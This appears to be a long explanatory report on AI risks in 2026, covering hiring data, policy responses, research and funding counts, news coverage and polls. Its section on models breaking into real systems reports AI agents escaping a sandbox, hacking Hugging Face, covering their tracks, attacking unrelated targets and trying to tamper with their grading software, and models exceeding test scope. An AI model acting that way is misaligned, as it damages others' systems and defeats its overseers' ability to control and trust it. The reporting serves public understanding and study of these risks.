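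RAISE US has a stake in the subject. It aims to help workers train for an economy with AI, and about two dozen companies and philanthropies support it, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Even so, its researchers warned that AI might not explain the whole gap.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI are much rarer. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs. The count could be too high, because companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because they rarely announce when they decide not to replace someone who left.

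Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend. So AI may have created more jobs in construction than employers said it had eliminated elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows for this kind of new work, but these jobs do little for a graphic designer who lacks the skills to do them.

### Why unemployment stayed low

US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, but unemployment was only 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring can fall without raising unemployment, because the unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one.

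Suppose a town has 960 people in work and 40 looking for work, an unemployment rate of 4.0%. Thirty workers retire during the year, and nobody is laid off.

| | Young people ready to start work | Young people hired | Change in jobs | Unemployment rate after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing population | 40 | 40 | +10 | 4.0% |
| Fewer young people | 30 | 30 | 0 | 4.0% |
| Less hiring, and the others go back to college | 30 | 25 | −5 | 4.0% |
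| Less hiring, and the others look for work | 30 | 25 | −5 | 4.5% |

In the third row, five young people who wanted jobs have none, but the unemployment rate excludes them because they are not looking. It would also count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a care home as employed. The official rate would show a problem only in the last row.

The second row resembles what happened in the United States. Economists used to think a healthy labor market there needed 150,000 to 200,000 new jobs a month. Federal Reserve economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos calculated that in 2026 fewer than 10,000 were enough to keep unemployment steady, the lowest figure in at least 65 years, according to 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm. This was mainly because the population was growing only 0.4% a year.

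A weak jobs report is therefore poor evidence that AI is destroying work, and a low unemployment rate is poor evidence that it isn't.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

At least two other changes happened at about the same time as the spread of AI. Rising interest rates made it more expensive for companies to expand, and technology firms and other employers of office workers needed fewer new staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic. SIEPR notes that other researchers in the United States and Britain found that hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI began to decline in 2022. AI is unlikely to have started that decline, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year, while American interest rates had been rising since March.

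It is also hard to know when an effect of AI should appear. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that companies may change their hiring plans before they adopt any AI. A manager who expects software to do the work of junior analysts next year may stop recruiting them now. An economist who compared companies that use AI with companies that don't would count that manager's company as unaffected. At other companies, the effect may come years after they buy the software, once they have reorganized the work.

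A fall in interest rates would provide a rough test of whether AI or expensive borrowing did more to reduce the hiring of young office workers. If companies started hiring them again, AI was probably the smaller cause. Otherwise, the evidence that AI was to blame would be stronger.

Some economists think governments should prepare without waiting for the answer. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argued in November 2026 for prioritizing full employment over cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress made a similar proposal in 1966, recommending that the government act as employer of last resort.

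### Models that broke into real systems

For most of its history, the argument about misalignment relied on hypothetical systems or small experiments, but by the summer of 2026 there were real incidents to study.

In the most serious case, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no connection to the internet. About 700 AI agents then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to cover their tracks, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). They were trying to complete the test. They also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that was grading them, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A coding assistant that rewrites its tests has the same fault, but doesn't damage other people's property. OpenAI stopped much of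 its model development for two weeks in August to improve its defenses.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic ran an automated scan of about 481 million records of its models' activity. The scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which revealed no other incident as serious.

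Finding so few cases in so many records is not reassuring, because Claude did the closer review. The search would have missed any misbehavior that Claude failed to recognize or chose not to report.

It is also debatable whether these four cases were misalignment. The testers had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access. A human security tester with the same briefing might have attacked the same computers in good faith.

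That excuse is less convincing for a British case in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model called Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

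In all of these tests, people had removed safeguards that the companies put on their public products. The incidents are therefore better evidence of the models' goals, and of what models may do when little stops them, than of how often customers will face such behavior.

### September 2026

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate but did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

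Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements on September 9. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the company was open to slowing AI development alongside its rivals, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

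On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower AI progress (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, which is roughly the process I. J. Good described in 1965. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

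He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, although compliance would be hard to verify.

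Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two would now let researchers find and fix faults in models that can deceive and attack. This answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with the time during a pause, but leaves open whether a year or two would be enough.

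By September 14, Altman had named the two outcomes that worried him most: people losing control of AI, and AI giving one person, company or country enormous power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Amodei's essay listed loss of control, misuse in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Misalignment was on both lists. Job loss was at most part of the economic disruption Amodei listed, and unfair treatment was on neither list.

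The companies had something to gain from looking powerful. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) noted that cynics could see why companies would talk up their technology before such a sale. A slowdown that binds everyone also protects whoever is ahead, and Amodei argued that the leading developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. But self-interest is a poor explanation for Coxon, who left the industry, and Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety.

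### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

The Accord is one page long and voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also agreed to guard against models accessing systems without authorization, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

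OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules and Amodei for limits on the pace of development, but the Accord provided neither and mentioned future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On December 3 the White House announced that the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

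The reported terms are about companies keeping control of their own systems. They contain nothing on employment or discrimination.

### How low is "low"?

The evidence an outside auditor sees limits how useful its audit can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own assessment that autumn and showed how much that evidence could establish.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers misalignment, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It based the new estimate on several claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models might recognize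 tests more often than it believed.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), appeared on October 20. They agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

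Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much more access to private data than it had for the first. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

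The two reviews are less reassuring together than either is alone. If the risk was low because the models were weak, it rises as they improve, and METR thought the models might already have been speeding up their own improvement. The low-risk judgment also applies to July 2026, so it is little evidence about later models.

### The critics of autumn 2026

Some critics again argued, as in 2023, that warnings of extinction distract from more immediate threats. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was interviewed by Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He accepted that people should worry about an apocalypse but complained that existential risk was "stealing all the attention". He wanted policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. He said most chief executives he spoke to did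 not want pure automation, and that firing all the staff and replacing them with AI is "not how you build competitive advantage".

Philip Ball, a British science writer, objected to how journalists treated the warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complained that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, a number that seemed "plucked out of thin air". In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, so that people assumed those who build AI must know best what it will do.

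Ball is right that the 10% is a personal estimate, not a measurement. But any estimate close to zero is also a personal one, so his objection is more a reason to be uncertain than to feel reassured.

He also thought that talk of models "going rogue" hides who is responsible. He cited Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards and accidentally left its models a route to the internet. She thought the company simply lacked proper security. Poor security explains how the models got out but not why they then attacked another company, which is what worries people who study misalignment. A company can be to blame for both the escape and the attack.

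The critics disagreed about which issues the attention to extinction was crowding out. Mollick mentioned jobs and schools. Ball listed fraud, sexual images of children, copyright infringement and political deepfakes, which are mostly misuse. Neither mentioned biased decisions about jobs, loans or medical care, which had been the main example of a present harm in earlier versions of the argument.

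### Campaigns, a bill and a compact

Job loss got more attention in the midterm elections of November 2026 than Mollick's complaint would suggest. Candidates of both parties campaigned on it, on children's use of chatbots, and on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Discrimination was not a leading theme.

Democrats won both houses of Congress, but AI does not seem to have decided many races. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that it affected only some local contests and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favored AI safety did well, and those funded by the AI industry did poorly. Transformer thought the results made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

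The most radical proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was about loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

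A pause would also slow the automation of work, so people who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction could both support the bill. But a pause would do nothing about software that companies already use, whether it replaces recruiters or rejects applicants unfairly.

In September, Ball called British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's position on AI "nebulous". On November 30, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, as Business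 Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

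## Which risks researchers study and funders pay for

Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses in November 2026, but almost no papers at AI research conferences cover the subject. Papers there on AI's risks are mainly about fairness, privacy and, increasingly, safety.

### Safety papers overtake ethics papers

Silva and Serena Oduro did the largest count, to find out whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. They analyzed 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. They used a language model to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or something else, based on its title and abstract. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics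 papers, together 9% of the total.

The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, 0.5% of all papers. The number rose to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4% of that year's papers. Ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but because the conferences also grew, the share of papers on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, ending at 6.0%. Ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew, which is some evidence against the distraction argument, although ethics research might have grown faster without the competition.

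The overall lead in 2025 was only 69 papers, small enough that labeling errors could reverse it. When Silva and Oduro had a different model repeat the second pass on a sample, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 85% of cases. Safety was well ahead, however, at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, with 1,255 papers to 836.

### How the definition affects the count

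Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because such research determines which risks lead AI companies to act. A broader definition would include work on making ordinary software reliable.

The definition of safety makes a large difference. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader one to sort papers from many of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, but Silva and Oduro had put only 27% of these in their own safety class. They had classed most of the others as reliability or as having no focus on risk. Agreement on ethics papers was 81%. With the broader definition,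 safety would probably have overtaken ethics before 2025.

The narrow definition also makes safety's growth look somewhat faster. It includes papers about tricking language models but classes those about tricking image classifiers as reliability. As researchers switched from image classifiers to language models, similar work began to count as safety. Papers on these attacks and defenses against them make up about a quarter of the safety papers, so the switch explains only part of the growth.

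The findings about race depend on the definition too. The model followed rules that put most papers on social bias in language models under ethics, so safety papers were bound to mention race less often. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race. Only three used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm. Yet some of the 254 are about safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that harm speakers of African American English.

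### What the papers are about

Three subjects account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers from what happens inside it), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as people intend). Fairness and discrimination is the largest group among the ethics papers, at 42%.

The table regroups the counts by Silva and Oduro so that safety and ethics papers can be compared.

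| Subject | Papers | Share of safety and ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 28% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 15% |
| Interpretability | 761 | 12% |
| Other safety research, mainly on training and overseeing models | 736 | 11% |
| Attacks on models, safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities | 685 | 11% |
| Labor and data work | 58 | 1% |
| Other ethics research | 1,414 | 22% |

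If the row on attacks and safeguards is counted as misuse and the other safety research as misalignment, then misalignment, unfairness and job loss make up 52% of the papers. The loose claim that these three concerns dominate is then true on this measure. But the definition of safety includes interpretability papers even when they offer only general insight into how small experimental models work. Without interpretability, the three concerns' share falls to 40% and the loose claim is false. The strict claim is false either way, because privacy has far more papers than job loss.

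These totals cover six years, so they don't show how quickly the balance has changed. In 2025 alone, there were more than twice as many safety papers as fairness papers.

Few safety papers study the most alarming dangers. Only 28, or 1.3%, are about deception by models, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Silva and Oduro find this surprising because the threat of catastrophe is the field's justification. The number may be low partly because the count leaves out reports that companies and nonprofits publish on their own websites, where such research often appears. Anthropic published its hacking incidents this way, as METR did its reviews. Alignment training also deals with misalignment, though usually in its milder forms.

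Safety researchers mostly measure models. About 94% of their papers rely on automated scores, while about 1% study people and 0.8% draw on evidence from deployed systems. Harm to people or social groups comes up in 11% of safety abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. For example, a paper on red-teaming may report how often an attack made a model produce forbidden text without identifying who would be hurt.

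### Two communities that seldom meet

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together in the AI safety and AI ethics communities. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for terms typical of safety or ethics and had a language model check the results, which left 6,442 papers. About 83% of collaborations were within a single community.

That figure overstates the separation, because the researchers labeled authors by the same papers that connect them to their co-authors. Writing a safety paper together makes both people look more like safety researchers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, although a single term from the other field could be enough to make a record mixed.

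A better test is how often a short chain of co-authors links a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of such pairs were linked within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The two communities are therefore further apart than chance would explain, but not completely cut off.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the communities. The figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors, and little of it is specific to safety and ethics.

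Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked whether researchers who never write together still discuss each other's work. They used 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, which included preprints because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. A language model scored how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined ideas from both.

In 95.4% of the papers, both scores were low. The other 163 papers fell into three groups:

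- 72 combined concerns from both fields without discussing where the fields disagree.
- 59 discussed the other field seriously and also combined ideas from both.
- 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject its approach.

A low score need not reflect hostility or a decision to stay out of the argument, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement". For example, a researcher with a better way to measure bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to mention superintelligence. Less than 1% of the papers were confrontational, which suggests that the quarrel of 2023 took place mostly in open letters and the press. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach. That fits Häggström's impression that most calls for silence came from people in AI ethics.

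About 31% of the papers that seriously connect the two fields deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a model should follow, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the papers that connect the fields deals with making models resistant to attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. This omission is a problem because a safeguard can affect fairness, as the filters for toxic language did.

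### Why job loss is missing

The count of 58 papers on labor and data work is a poor measure of how much research exists on AI and employment. The category also covers people who prepare data for AI systems, whose complaint is often bad working conditions rather than unemployment. More importantly, economists do the main research on job loss, and they usually publish in economics journals and working papers, which all three studies left out. The studies therefore cannot show whether more researchers work on job loss or on fairness.

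Computer scientists and economists study different AI risks for practical reasons. A computer scientist can test for bias or bad behavior with only the model itself. Finding out whether companies have stopped hiring graduates takes payroll records, job advertisements and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, which is ordinary work for labor economists. One exception was Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher who worked with the economist Carl Frey to estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

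Job loss therefore looks neglected in a count of AI conference papers. Inequality and employment quality appear in 44% of the documents in MIT's review of risk lists, but papers on labor and data work make up only 1% of the safety and ethics papers. Computer scientists evidently recognize the problem but leave it to others.

### Who pays for safety

Philanthropic funding for AI safety started small, with $11 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy in 2015. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since become by far the largest funder. It made roughly $46 million in public grants for AI safety in 2023, though that figure may not cover exactly the same work as the totals it now publishes.

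Those totals have risen quickly. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to exceed $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. It said it was giving more mainly because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because organizations need time to grow before other donors' money reaches them. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

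Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders. Manifund, itself a small funder, last updated the list on November 1.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
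| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** |

The totals are rough. Some money is counted twice, because funders give to one another. Many of the 2026 figures are plans, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for this work. Large grants often cover several years, so the recipients won't spend all of the $1.85 billion in 2026. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's own figure and Manifund's count from Coefficient Giving's public records differ by $58 million.

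Estimates of funding for the whole field differ more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Manifund's total for 2025 is in the same range, even though the largest funder more than doubled its giving between those two years, so the two estimates must cover different things.

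Whichever total is right, the money comes from few people. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of the funds of Coefficient Giving, which accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

### What the totals leave out

Governments and companies also pay for research. The Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million, partly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, according to Manifund. These sums exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be a large part of the total.

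The table also covers only funders of AI safety, not foundations that support civil-rights groups or research on fairness, so it can't show how much more money safety receives than ethics. Funding to address job loss is just as hard to compare, because much of it, like the donations to RAISE US, goes to helping workers.

Some safety funders have started to pay for economics too. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that is adding programs on the economics of AI. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate program on AI's economic effects.

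Misuse gets a larger share of the money than of the papers. Coefficient Giving raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, while Silva and Oduro found only one safety paper in six years that was mainly about biological risks. The comparison is not quite fair, because biosecurity includes protection against natural diseases and its researchers rarely publish at machine-learning conferences. Still, anyone who looked only at conference papers would badly underestimate how seriously funders take engineered pandemics.

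### How many people work on safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work. The estimate relies on a list of known organizations, and a reader pointed out some that were missing.

Figures for the AI companies are even less certain. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

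Far more people have written about safety than work on it full-time. Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition and found 9,634 authors whose papers were all about safety, but 87% of them had only one paper in the collection. Some were students starting a career in safety, but many others were probably machine-learning researchers who wrote one paper on the subject and moved on.

### Did the money come first?

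Critics who say that wealthy donors created the interest in AI safety are partly right about the early years. Open Philanthropy set out in 2015 to build a field that hardly existed. Its later scholarships and training programs prepared people to write papers when interest grew. But five years after the first grants, the ten conferences accepted only 34 safety papers in a year.

Most of the large grants came after the papers. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, but researchers had to submit the 2024 papers months before the conferences, so grants made that year could have paid for few of them. Coefficient Giving admitted in October 2025 that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was "playing catch-up".

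Most of the new authors also seem to come from outside the network these donors support. In 2026, only about one in six safety papers at the largest machine-learning conferences had a visible link to a specialist safety organization or funder. The release of ChatGPT is a more likely cause of the increase, because it gave thousands of researchers a powerful system with obvious faults to study.

The 2026 grants are large enough to show whether donors can change what researchers study. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of AI control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Control was the main subject of only two conference papers between 2020 and 2025. If control's share of papers rises much faster than that of interpretability or red-teaming over the next few years, the grants will probably be part of the reason.

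## Which risks the news, the public and experts put first

Papers and grants show what specialists choose to work on. News coverage and opinion polls involve far more people, and job loss ranks much higher in both than it does at AI conferences. When experts judged which risks could do the most harm within five years, they ranked other dangers highest, such as cyberattacks and concentrated power.

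### What the news covered

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied English-language news about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described harmful effects of AI, summarized each effect and sorted it into a category. It found 47,731 effects in 16,312 articles. An article can count toward several categories, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

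| Category | Share of articles | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Mainly economic effects (25.3%), and deception and manipulation (18.5%) |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Mainly privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%) |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Mental health, overreliance, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images, hate speech, instructions for weapons |
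| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control, misalignment |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining for hardware |

Economic effects were the most common subject, but that category covers risks such as financial instability as well as job loss. Discrimination was about as common as privacy, and misalignment was only part of a category that appeared in one article in fourteen. The three concerns therefore did not take the top three places in this sample.

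The looser claim, that these three risks make up most of the total, is harder to judge. Economic effects, discrimination and existential risk would appear in less than 46% of the articles even if no article covered more than one of them. But when Allaham and colleagues checked the model's choices against their own labels for 1,060 effects, they found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category.

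The researchers started with twelve categories and dropped six that the model could not identify reliably. One of the six was about structure and power, so the study can't show whether journalists neglected power concentration.

Existential risk's share of coverage was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9% of articles, and lowest in Africa. It was not close to being the most covered risk in any region.

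The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, this time using the seven domains of MIT's AI Risk Repository. GPT-4o did much better with these broader categories. The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered each of four domains.

| | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
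|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

Misuse came first in four of the six countries, even though the socioeconomic domain combines job loss with power concentration, environmental harm and three other risks. Job loss alone would have a smaller share than the first column shows. Fairness alone would also have a smaller share than the discrimination figures show, because they include hate speech and other toxic content.

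The two studies don't confirm each other independently, because they used the same news database and covered the same period. Both missed many articles behind paywalls. For the six countries, the researchers downloaded only 17.5% of the articles they had identified.

These news counts end before economists found signs of AI's effects in payroll records and before AI company staff warned of extinction in September 2026. Existential risk has probably had a larger share of the news since then, but the counts can't show how much larger.

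### The same word for opposite complaints

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* also compares American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets covered misuse in 43% of their articles, compared with 36% for left-leaning outlets, and discrimination and toxicity in 36%, compared with 25%. Left-leaning outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more often, in 37% of their articles compared with 26%. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

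Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often reported on unfairness to different groups, so these numbers alone don't establish that right-leaning outlets cared more about fairness. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of color, and that police had wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after face recognition software identified her as a carjacking suspect.

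Coverage of misuse also differed by political leaning. Outlets on the right described governments using AI to suppress conservative opinions, while outlets on the left described extremists using it to spread conspiracy theories about voting.

Outlets wrote about extinction in less partisan language, but right-leaning ones covered it more. In the 27-country sample, 9.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets covered existential risk, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning ones. When left-leaning American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they focused on unreliable products, such as chatbots whose safeguards users could easily get around.

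### Why polls disagree

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The article also compares five surveys of general attitudes toward AI, and in every one more Americans were negative than positive.

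When pollsters ask about AI risks one at a time, majorities express concern about most of them, not just extinction (73%). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that people would use it to cause political chaos. About two-thirds feared that AI companions would replace human relationships. These numbers are too similar to show which risk people care about most, especially as the polls differ in date and wording.

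People seem to consider AI less pressing when surveys ask them to compare it with other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the paper's authors, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in the same survey 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

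An invented example shows how people can honestly give both kinds of answer. In it, 100 people each score three AI risks from 0 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counts as "concerned".

| | Job loss | Scams | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 50 people | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Scores from 30 people | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Scores from 20 people | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| **People who are concerned** | **80** | **80** | **100** |
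| **People who worry about it most** | **50** | **30** | **20** |
| **People who worry about it least** | **20** | **0** | **80** |

Pollsters would find that extinction worried everyone if they asked about each risk separately, but that it came last if they asked people for their biggest worry. A politician needs the first kind of question to learn whether voters would accept a law against dangerous AI, and the second to choose what to campaign on.

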